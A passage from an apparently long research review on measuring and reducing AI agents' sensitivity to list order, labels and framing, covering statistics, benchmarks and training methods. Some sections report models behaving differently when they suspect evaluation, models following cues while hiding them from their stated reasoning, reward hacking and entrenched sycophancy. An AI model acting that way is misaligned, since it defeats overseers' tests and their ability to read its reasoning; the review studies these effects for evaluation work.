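The agent chose the target in 64 percent of searches when the target came first and 49 percent when it came second. The position effect is this net shift of 15 percentage points. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from roughly 9 to 21 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 46 searches in which the choice changed. If order had no effect, these should split about evenly between the two directions. The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5 percent of the time, and would reach 19.6 about once in 100,000 tests. Using the same searches in both orders also makes the estimate more precise. With a separate set of 200 searches for each order, the standard error would be about 4.9 points.

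The agent clearly shows a position effect, but the tester may not know whether it is too large. Suppose the tester decided beforehand to accept a shift of up to 10 points. The interval includes values above and below 10, so the test can neither pass nor fail the agent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. The tester can then run more searches, or measure the price-equivalent to see how much money the first place is worth.

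### Why the tester needs identical runs

An agent that chose between the two flights by tossing a coin would have a flip rate of about 50 percent and no position effect. The 23 percent flip rate therefore means little until the tester knows how often the choice changes when the list stays the same. Random changes affect the net shift less, because they go in both directions equally often and tend to cancel out.

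To measure random variation, the tester runs each version of each list at least twice. Suppose that in one search the agent chooses the target with probability p₁ when it is listed first and p₂ when it is listed second. If the runs are independent, then

```
P(choices differ between the two orders)
  − average P(choices differ between identical runs) = (p₁ − p₂)²
```

If identical runs disagreed 10 percent of the time, 13 points of the 23 percent flip rate would be due to order. Those 13 points are the average of the squared shifts, and their square root is 36 points, far more than the average shift of 15 points. Order would therefore have to affect some searches much more than others. For example, a shift of about 90 points in one search out of six, with no shift in the rest, would give roughly these figures.

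Tests need repeated identical runs even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two identical runs of a coding agent at temperature zero had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5 percent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared ten identical runs per agent and found that temperature zero never reduced the variation. A gain of 3 percentage points in a single run could be due to chance.

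Measured position effects can also vary between runs. In a test Żatuchin describes, GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another on the same day.

### How averaging can hide a position preference

Counterbalancing, as in the price-equivalent test, averages over both orders, which makes an agent that always picks the first option look indifferent between the options. Such an agent chooses flight B when B comes first and flight C when C comes first, so each flight gets half of the choices.

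*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that this really is indifference. A model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" might pick "A" every time. In support, the paper found that many models' choices fit a consistent set of preferences much better when averaged over both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that position mattered mostly when two options were close in value.

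A tester can check whether an agent uses position only to break ties by including some easy choices. If two flights differ only in that one is 100 euros cheaper, such an agent will book the cheaper one in either order. An agent that ignores the options will keep booking whichever is listed first.

Using only easy choices can hide an agent's sensitivity to presentation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied details such as company names, tool names and formatting in a share-trading scenario. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0 to 88.7 percent of trials, depending on the version of the scenario. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke them in 27,000 trials. That is a good result for this decision, but we can infer little from it about how the same changes would affect those three models when two options are nearly equal.

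### PriceBench

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measures preferences only for models whose choices are stable enough when the order of the options changes. The benchmark has 3,600 bookings based on 179 real hotels in New York, and half of the bookings offer two options while the rest offer three. Each of 28 models made every booking twice, with the options in a different order each time. Kireyev calculated how often each model picked whichever of two reference hotels came earlier, and excluded any model whose rate fell outside 15 to 85 percent.

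Five small models failed the test by usually picking the hotel listed earlier. Llama 3.2 1B did so every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B at least 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 88 percent of the time. All five gave valid answers and favored the earlier hotel in both orders, so neither formatting errors nor a preference for certain hotels can explain the result.

For the other 23 language models, Kireyev fitted a logit model, the kind of choice model used in ACES, with a separate term for position. The language models' preferences differed widely. On the same two-option tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

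A model can pass the 15–85 percent check and still be sensitive to order. Mistral-Nemo 12B passed with a rate of 80.7 percent, and some Qwen3 models passed although they picked the later hotel about 80 percent of the time. A rate near 50 percent can also come from random choice. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3 0.6B's rate fell from 98.5 to 52.2 percent, but its choices were still almost unrelated to the hotels' price or quality.

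The estimated preferences also depended on the format. Phi-4 Mini's apparent willingness to pay for one extra review point (out of ten) was $1,020 in the standard format and $147 when it reasoned before answering. The ranking of models varied less between formats. PriceBench gives each model the hotels in a single prompt, so it does not test agents that search for hotels, open pages and make several tool calls.

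### What other benchmarks change

Most robustness benchmarks change the user's request or introduce errors into tools, and few change only how a tool presents correct results. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The benchmark's metamorphic relations change the request by replacing words with synonyms, reordering constraints and, at the higher level of perturbation, adding distractions and corrections. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent at that level.

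Gupta scored each run by the final state of the system, for example whether a confirmed booking existed in the right passenger's name. This scoring method also suits tests of tool outputs, because two runs can use different words or steps and still reach the same decision.

ReliabilityBench changes tool outputs only by injecting faults such as timeouts, truncated responses, outdated data and altered field structures. Altered structures are the closest to a change of presentation, but ReliabilityBench does not test them separately. Its separate tests of other faults were small. Success was 93.75 percent with rate limits alone and 96.25 percent with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80.

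de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used no tools, despite the title. They gave seven open models 19 science problems, each in eight versions. One version was unchanged, and the others were paraphrased, reordered, lengthened, shortened, set in an academic or business context, or contrasted with another scenario. A response counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable at 79.6 percent, and gpt-oss-20b the least at 27.0 percent. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

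The study is weak evidence about decisions. The similarity score compares the meaning of texts, so a correct answer can lose points for using business vocabulary. Each model answered each version only once, at temperature 0.7, and the stability rates include random variation. De Zarzà and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrasting version does not strictly preserve the meaning.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) is the most relevant benchmark for tool outputs. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, with 16 simulated tools. Renaming, reordering or regrouping the fields in a tool's response reduced the average success rate to 46 percent, from 98 percent on unchanged tasks. But success meant recovering one expected result, not choosing among several options, and some new field names may have been less clear than the originals.

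*AgentRobustBench* (2026) changes requests and tool descriptions and makes tools time out, while the tool errors in *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) consist of wrong or misleading content. Neither benchmark focuses on how tool outputs are presented, so a designer who wants to know whether the order of results affects an agent's choice of flight would still have to test it directly.

### Artificial settings

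An agent may act differently in a test if it notices that the setting is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can distort tests of harmful behaviour. A model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks its environment is simulated, and less if it thinks someone is evaluating its conduct.

An agent's doubts about whether its setting is real could also distort tests of presentation. An agent that thinks a shop is a mock-up may not bother to compare prices, while one that suspects a test may compare them unusually carefully. Using the same setting for both versions of the output removes any influence that affects them equally, but it does not help if one version looks more artificial than the other, for instance because a single flight has an odd label.

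It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot tasks, and the visible reasoning suggested that the model suspected an evaluation in 19 percent of single-turn runs and 6 percent of runs with continuing feedback. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of its runs that showed this suspicion and 39 percent of those that did not. But this is only a correlation, and in one run a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and still carried out the hazardous instruction.

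More realistic settings can make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models recognised simulated deployments as tests far less often than they recognised traditional evaluations. The rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes another approach, running the model inside the actual software that developers deploy it with.

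A presentation test can similarly intercept real search results and change only their order before the agent reads them. ABxLab already edits web pages in this way. The tester would still have to stop the agent from spending real money, so the last step would remain artificial.

### Long tasks

Small effects can add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 decisions and presentation has an independent 3 percent chance of changing each one, at least one decision will change in about 46 percent of tasks (1 − 0.97²⁰). Not every change will affect the outcome, since the agent may correct it later or reach the same result by another route.

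A test that records only whether an agent succeeds can miss extra work the agent did along the way. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on long tasks with information removed, irrelevant material added or errors introduced. In a case study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, these changes raised the average number of tokens in a successful run by 73 percent. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase.

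Paired runs also become harder to compare once they diverge. If one agent opens flight B's page and the other opens flight C's, they read different text and face different choices from then on. The tester can save a run just before the tool returns its result and continue it with each version of that result, as Zhang, Chundur and colleagues did with GPT-5.2's simulation reports. Separately recording what the agent opened and what it chose, as Xiao and Yu did, can also show where the difference arose.

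Testing one change at a time can miss combined effects. When Zheng, Wu and Chang combined two moderate changes, such as confusingly similar tools and competing results, average success was 45 percent, compared with 62 percent when they applied only the more harmful change in each pair.

### Testing again after an update

Terragni recommends repeating metamorphic tests whenever the model, the prompt or the conditions of use change. Results for one version may not apply to the next. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the disruptions reduced GLM-5.2's score on professional tasks by 27 percent, compared with 41 percent for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. On tasks with ordinary software tools, however, GLM-5.2's score fell by 56 percent and GLM-5.1's by 22 percent. The second comparison is uncertain, because GLM-5.2 solved only four of the 25 tasks even without disruptions.

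Switching to a smaller model from the same family can matter as much as an update. In PriceBench, one extra review point was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano.

Repeated testing can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, a set of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple agents are much cheaper to test, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of runs by 78 percent.

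Comparing two versions of a model also takes more data than testing one. If the tester repeated the 200 flight searches with a new version and got a similar standard error, a difference of less than about 9 points between the two net shifts could easily be due to chance. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in ACES showed, the tester can't rely on version names to know when to test again.

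## How can agents be made less sensitive to presentation?

The simplest remedies change the prompt, the tool output or the number of times the agent chooses, without retraining the model. Other methods retrain the model to make the same choice when the presentation changes. Retraining has reduced several kinds of sensitivity, mostly in small open models, but a model that learns to resist misleading text can still depend on list order. Both approaches can also make an agent ignore rankings and endorsements that carry real information.

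### Warnings in the prompt

Warnings are easy to add but have worked poorly. In ACES, telling agents to ignore position did little. Adding that the user was price sensitive helped more, and it also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag. Allouah and colleagues conclude that reducing position bias probably requires changes to the system's design, because instructions alone don't remove all of it.

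General warnings can also make a model less accurate. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on two-choice questions with false claims added, such as that "90% of people" chose the wrong answer. A prompt telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on these questions from 68 to 75 percent but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 70 to 65 percent. On other questions, without false claims, the same kind of prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 66 to 41 percent.

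Cuvin and colleagues wrote a more specific warning for web agents, which defines individual tricks such as boxes ticked in advance and charges that appear only at the last step. An agent can check for these tricks, but the warning doesn't cover any that its writers didn't think of.

### Converting outputs to a standard form

Software can rewrite a tool's output before the agent reads it. For the flights to Copenhagen, it could sort the list by departure time, replace each refund rule with the number of euros returned on cancellation, and delete the `was_eur` field. If two servers returned the same flights in different orders and words, the agent would then read the same text in both cases, and its choices could differ only because of random variation between runs.

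A converter that puts all tool outputs in the same format makes their presentation constant but not neutral. If an agent favours the first item and the converter always sorts by departure time, the agent will favour early flights in every search. It would pass any test that shuffled the server's results, because the converter would sort them again, and the traveller would still get the wrong flight. The designer must also decide which fields carry no useful information, and a converter that deletes every recommendation deletes good advice too.

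Models may perform worse when tools are presented in an unfamiliar form. Tajdini and colleagues replaced the names in tool listings with neutral ones such as `function_01`, without retraining the models. In some tests, a costlier or slower version of a tool had the familiar name, and the task called for the cheaper or faster one. Neutral names raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on these tests from 24 to 42 percent, but lowered it from 64 to 62 percent on listings that had not been altered this way. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by about two points on both kinds of listing.

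### Choosing under several orders

Another remedy is to have the agent choose several times, with the options in a different order each time, and combine the answers. *Found in the Middle* (2023) did this for ranking. It shuffled the list several times, collected a ranking from each shuffle, and took the ranking that put the fewest pairs of items in the opposite order from the collected rankings. For a single choice, a majority vote is enough.

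*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) measured how much this helps. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 requests, such as a picture of a Chilean family lunch. The model was a judge rather than an agent with tools, but picking one image from a set is similar to picking one product from a page. People had already rated how well each image matched its request, from 0 to 1. Seo showed the model the images in three orders, rotating the list so that each image moved to a new position.

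The model picked the first image in 49 percent of its choices, where chance would give 28 percent, and its choice changed with the order for 60 percent of the requests. With one order, its images had an average rating of 0.770, against 0.730 for random choice and 0.929 for the best image available. The table shows the gain over random choice under different rules, measured on the requests that each rule decides:

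| Rule | Requests decided (%) | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use one order | 100 | 0.039 |
| Majority vote over three orders | 100 | 0.065 |
| Decide only if at least two orders agree | 81 | 0.094 |
| Decide only if all three agree | 40 | 0.141 |

With voting, the model achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, up from about a fifth. The last rule looks best because it separates good decisions from bad ones, but it does not change any choice that it keeps. It leaves 179 of the 300 requests to be decided some other way, and on those the model did slightly worse than random.

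The value of such a rule depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger version, chose the first image no more often than chance and had a gain of 0.097 with one order. Its choice still changed with the order for 43 percent of requests. Even on those it beat random choice by 0.068, so requiring agreement between orders would mostly have discarded good decisions.

Two different models can agree on a bad choice when they share a preference for certain positions. The 4B model and a weaker model both favoured early images, and on the 59 requests where they agreed, the 4B model's choices were worse than random. Scoring each image separately with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text, gave a gain of 0.069. This is about the same as the gain from voting, and the order of the images cannot affect the scores.

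Sensitivity to order is harder to remove when lists are longer. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) tested a model that picks one of eight candidate database queries. The researchers shuffled the starting order and measured how often the final pick stayed the same, which would happen about 13 percent of the time if the model chose at random. Combining answers from several orders of the full list gave 23 percent. Comparing candidates in smaller groups gave 29 percent, and adding a tie-breaking step raised this to 33 percent, so the final pick still changed with the starting order about two thirds of the time.

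### What the extra choices cost

Rotating a list of n options through n orders puts every option in every position once, so an agent doesn't have to try every possible order. Three flights require three choices instead of six, and eight products require eight instead of 40,320. Seo's model took a median of 3.5 seconds to make one choice and 10.6 seconds to make three.

The number of extra model calls depends on which steps the agent repeats. Suppose a booking takes 12 calls and only the last one chooses the flight. Making that choice with the flights in three different orders adds two calls, or 17 percent. Making every call three times adds 24 calls, which triples the total. But an agent that repeats only the last choice still can't consider a page it never opened.

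Stopping once two of the three orders agree saves some calls, because the third cannot change the vote. In Seo's data, all three orders agreed for 40 percent of the requests and exactly two agreed for another 40 percent. If the order that disagreed was equally likely to be any of the three, the first two would have agreed about 54 percent of the time, and each request would have needed roughly 2.5 calls on average instead of three.

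### Cross-Interface Policy Regularization

Retraining can avoid this overhead when the agent chooses a tool. In October 2026, Tajdini and colleagues proposed Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which trains an agent to choose the same tool when only the tool's presentation changes. They had argued that ordinary rewards cannot teach this, because an agent earns as much from a lucky shortcut as from reading the descriptions. CIPR uses three steps to add a penalty for inconsistency.

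1. **Neutral names.** Software renames every tool and parameter, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. The descriptions stay the same, and the agent has to read them to tell the tools apart.
2. **A perturbed copy.** The software makes a second version of the list. Every tool gains a degraded twin, whose description might call it deprecated or slower, or whose parameters might lack one that the task needs. The tools then get new neutral names and a new order.
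3. **A comparison.** Because the software built the copy, it knows which tools correspond. The training penalises the agent for giving corresponding tools different probabilities.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also measured the herding in the music experiment. Here, p and q are the agent's probabilities for each action, meaning a call to one of the tools or an answer without a call:

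```
KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over actions a of  p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

rescoring term = average, over the decisions in one response, of
                 KL(p with new tool names ‖ q with the original neutral names)

rollout term   = KL(average p over responses to the perturbed copy ‖
                    average q over responses to the original neutral list)

loss = task loss + λ₁ · rescoring term + λ₂ · rollout term
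```

For the rescoring term, the software swaps the tool names throughout a response the agent has already written, including in the reasoning. The reasoning is otherwise fixed, so any change in the probabilities comes from the names. For the rollout term, the agent writes new responses to each version, because an agent that sees the twins should reason about them. This takes more compute, since the agent has to produce an extra group of responses for every training prompt.

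Suppose that the agent calls the right tool with probability 0.8 under the original names, calls another tool with probability 0.1, and makes no call with probability 0.1. Under the new names, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is

```
0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1)
  = −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.32
```

If training moves the second set to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.05. A degraded twin is absent from the original list, so its probability there is zero, and the method replaces that zero with a tiny constant to keep the logarithm finite. With a constant of 10⁻¹², moving just 10 percentage points of probability from the right tool to its twin gives a divergence of about 2.4.

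### Held-out results

Tajdini and colleagues tested the agents with 13 kinds of change not used in training. Some put typing errors in the request or added tools with misleading names. Others added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool and gave the familiar name to the worse of the two. The table shows the percentage of fully correct calls. Multi-interface training uses the same neutral names and perturbed lists as CIPR but leaves out the KL terms.

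| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5-3B, held-out | Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | Qwen3.5-4B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Multi-interface | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| CIPR | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the varied lists and neutral names. The KL terms added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the published confidence intervals do not cover variation between runs, so these gains could be smaller or larger in a second run.

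The choice of training lists mattered more. When the perturbed list had one extra, similar tool instead of the twins and the shuffling, Qwen2.5-3B learned to rely on position. It made the correct call in 71 percent of the cost and speed tests when the better tool came first, and in 17 percent when the worse tool came first. With full CIPR, the figures were 61 and 47 percent, so order still had some influence.

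CIPR has other limits. The agent still needs the neutral names after training. In the order where full CIPR scored 61 percent, accuracy with the original names was 29 percent. On longer simulated customer-service tasks with unchanged tools, the larger CIPR model scored 68 on airline tasks and 57 on retail tasks, compared with 76 and 67 after ordinary training, though small samples make these figures uncertain. In one set of tests, the CIPR agent was also slightly more likely to make no call at all, which can make its behavior more consistent.

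All these tests changed how tools were offered to the agent, so using the method on tool outputs would be an extension. Tajdini and colleagues note, however, that the method needs only known equivalents and a probability for each action. A developer could show an agent the Copenhagen flights in two orders and penalise any difference in the probability of booking flight C. The counterpart of a degraded twin would be a copy of flight C with a higher fare, which would prevent the agent from avoiding the penalty by ignoring the flights' details.

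### Making a cue useless during training

Wang, Zhao and colleagues address cues instead of names. They reason that if a cue predicts the right answer even weakly during training, training for reward should teach the model to use it. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training, therefore attaches each cue to the right answer half the time and to a wrong answer the other half. The training cue was always a claim about what most people choose.

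The reward has three parts. The model earns 0.1 for a response in the required format and 1 for a correct answer. When the cue is wrong, it gains another 0.5 for resisting it and loses 0.5 for following it. When the cue is right, it loses 0.3 for rejecting it and gains nothing extra for agreeing. With two possible answers, the totals are:

| Model's answer | Cue supports the wrong answer | Cue supports the right answer |
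|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Wrong | −0.4 | −0.2 |

A model that always follows the cue averages a reward of 0.35, and one that always answers correctly averages 1.35. Although the cue is uninformative in the data, the reward scheme slightly favours going against it. Always choosing the opposite of the cue averages 0.70, compared with 0.525 for tossing a coin. An unsure model earns the most by following the cue only when it is at least 61 percent confident that the cued answer is right.

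After training, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on new subjects and on kinds of cue it had not met. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| False claim about the majority (the trained cue) | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| False claim about experts | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 45.9 | 85.0 |
| Right answer listed second | 47.7 | 40.9 |

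Part of the gain reflects better answers in general, since accuracy also rose without any cue. The 39-point gain against irrelevant details needs checking because the untrained model's scores on that test are nearly identical for the validation and test questions, which come from different subjects. This may be a copying error. The method did not reduce sensitivity to order.

### Training a model to match itself

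Consistency training, an older family of methods, does not require correct answers to train on. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions with no cue. They then added a sentence suggesting a randomly chosen answer and trained the model to give its original response anyway. On new tasks, the cue drew the model to a wrong answer 3 percent of the time, down from 23 percent before training. Across eight other biases that the training did not target, the average rate fell from 43 to 27 percent. Further training on the model's ordinary answers lowered that average only to 38 percent.

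Position was again the exception. The model's verdict on which of two texts was better changed with their order in 51 percent of cases before training and 49 percent after. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because a list's order isn't a sentence the model can learn to ignore. Developers who want agents to resist order effects should probably train them directly on shuffled lists. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) takes this approach, using questions on which a model's answer changed with the order of the options.

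*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested activation consistency training, which makes a model's internal activations on a prompt with a cue resemble those on the same prompt without it. Training on whole responses defended better than activation training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Activation training had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

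### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Training a model to reproduce an answer it wrote without a cue also trains it not to mention the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that the model may still follow the cue without saying so. An agent could book the flight labelled "recommended" because of that label but explain the choice entirely by price and arrival time. The training would then have made such mistakes harder to catch by reading the agent's reasoning.

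Their alternative, rate matching, leaves the wording of the response alone. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let T be 1 if a response picks the cued answer and 0 if it does not, and let p be the share that do. Each response to the version with the cue then earns

```
reward = −(p_cue − p_reference) · (T − p_cue)
```

Suppose the model picks the cued answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. A response that picks the cued answer then receives a reward of −0.35 · 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not receives −0.35 · (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates converge. It does not depend directly on how the response describes the cue.

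Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. For Llama, rate matching and the older method reduced cue-following by similar amounts. For GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced cue-following on average. In answers that a cue had changed, both models mentioned the cue much less often after the older training. After rate matching, neither model mentioned any of the five untrained cues significantly less often, although GPT-OSS-20B did mention the cue it had trained on less often.

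Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the older method, but at 256 responses per question it still required more than 16,000 responses. It also doesn't need a version without the cue, because it can pull several versions towards their average. That could suit lists, whose items always appear in some order, but Imran and colleagues did not test position, so this use remains untried.

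### Reducing sensitivity to framing

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, address framing without retraining. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to appeal to different values, to stress short-term or long-term results, or to sound more vivid. They then counted how often a model's choice between two options differed from its choice on the original text. Their method, VALIGN, combines three interventions:

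- A prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and let its core values guide it.
- The software asks the model which values it uses in decisions, records the internal activations, and later adds that direction, w, to the activations when the model decides.
- It compares activations on original and reworded texts to find four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which time and vividness wording changes them most. It then removes those directions.

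For an activation h, the last two steps are

```
h* = h + α · w
h′ = h* − (h*·v₁)v₁ − (h*·v₂)v₂ − (h*·v₃)v₃ − (h*·v₄)v₄
```

where α sets the strength of the push towards the model's stated values. The table shows the share of choices that changed, in percent, with no remedy, with an instruction to be objective, and with VALIGN:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
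| Mistral-7B | 21.9 | 52.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 53.1 | 21.1 |

The flip rate was much higher with the instruction than without it. Asking for reasoning before the choice also raised the flip rate. But random choice would also give a flip rate of about 50 percent, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing.

Some of VALIGN's improvement may be greater stability in general, since ordinary paraphrases changed Llama's choices about 20 percent of the time before the intervention. Some of the rewritten texts also preserve the facts only loosely. In one example, Hwang and colleagues treat "a post unsafe for people" and "a contested idea raising an open debate" as two framings of one post, but a reader could reasonably respond to them differently. The tests did not target gain and loss wordings like those of the refund rule. The method also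 requires access to a model's internals.

### Throwing away real information

The main objection to these methods is that an agent trained to ignore order or endorsements may ignore useful evidence. In the earlier flight example, ignoring an honest "recommended" mark would lower the agent's chance of booking the best flight from 60 percent to one third if it had no other information.

The price-equivalent that Buecheler and colleagues measure can be used to state the right target for training. It should be zero for two wordings of the same refund rule, but for a truthful best-seller claim it should equal what the claim is worth to the buyer, so training that reduces it to zero goes too far.

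The methods protect useful information to different degrees:

| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over several orders | Every fact and label | A relevance ranking |
| Standard form | Whatever the designer keeps | Advice in a deleted field |
| CIPR | Tool descriptions, including cost and speed | Information in names or order |
| Epistemic Independence Training | The habit of accepting a cued answer that is right | The greater reliability of some real cues |
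| Consistency training and rate matching | The model's judgement without the cue | Anything true that the cue adds |
| VALIGN | The full text | Some response to real urgency |

Good evidence supports CIPR on this point, because its agents became better at choosing tools by their stated cost and speed. They had learned to read descriptions more closely, and CIPR added its consistency terms to a reward for correct calls.

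Wang and colleagues tested the objection. A model trained only on misleading cues learned to go against cues in general. It kept its answer more often when a cue was wrong (84 percent, up from 64) but less often when a cue was right (71 percent, down from 90). Balanced training avoided this, and in a separate test with true expert endorsements it raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent.

That is reassuring about excessive scepticism, but it fits poorly with the method's stated aim of a model whose answer does not depend on the cue. True endorsements raised accuracy by 7 points before training and by 13 after, so their influence grew. The questions were also ones a model can answer by reasoning. A shopping agent often needs facts it cannot work out, such as how long a kettle lasts, and an honest endorsement may then be its best evidence.

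Researchers could vary how reliable a cue is across training examples and tell the agent how reliable it is in each one, for instance by stating whether an editor or a random number generator assigned the label. The agent would then get more reward by using the editor's labels and ignoring the random ones. None of these training experiments did this.

### Making existing faults more consistent

Consistency training has another risk, because its target is the model's own behaviour. If that behaviour is already wrong, training can spread it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 open models that had been given a fault on purpose. The table shows how the two methods described above changed the share of faulty responses, in percentage points:

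| Fault | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on an accidental pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in agreement was statistically clear only for matching activations. Africa and Mani explain that these models were already too agreeable before the training, so even their answers to prompts without the cue were often too agreeable. In the earlier studies, the models had answered such prompts properly, and copying those answers helped. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to protect against the increase. Averaged over the methods tested on Llama models, agreement rose by about 20 points in the untuned versions and hardly changed in the tuned ones.

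The test in the third row is the closest to a presentation cue. Models had learned to associate a word in a restaurant review, such as "ambiance", with a particular rating. Neither change was statistically clear. Methods that trained on the model's own selected or revised answers also made no overall difference.

An agent that books flights could acquire a fault in the same way. Suppose it favours the first item, and a developer trains it to choose the flight it would pick from a list sorted cheapest first, whatever order the list is in. The agent would learn to prefer the cheapest flight, even for travellers who asked for a nonstop one. Shuffling the list would not reveal this fault because the agent's choice would stay the same, so the developer would also need to test searches where the cheapest flight is the wrong answer.
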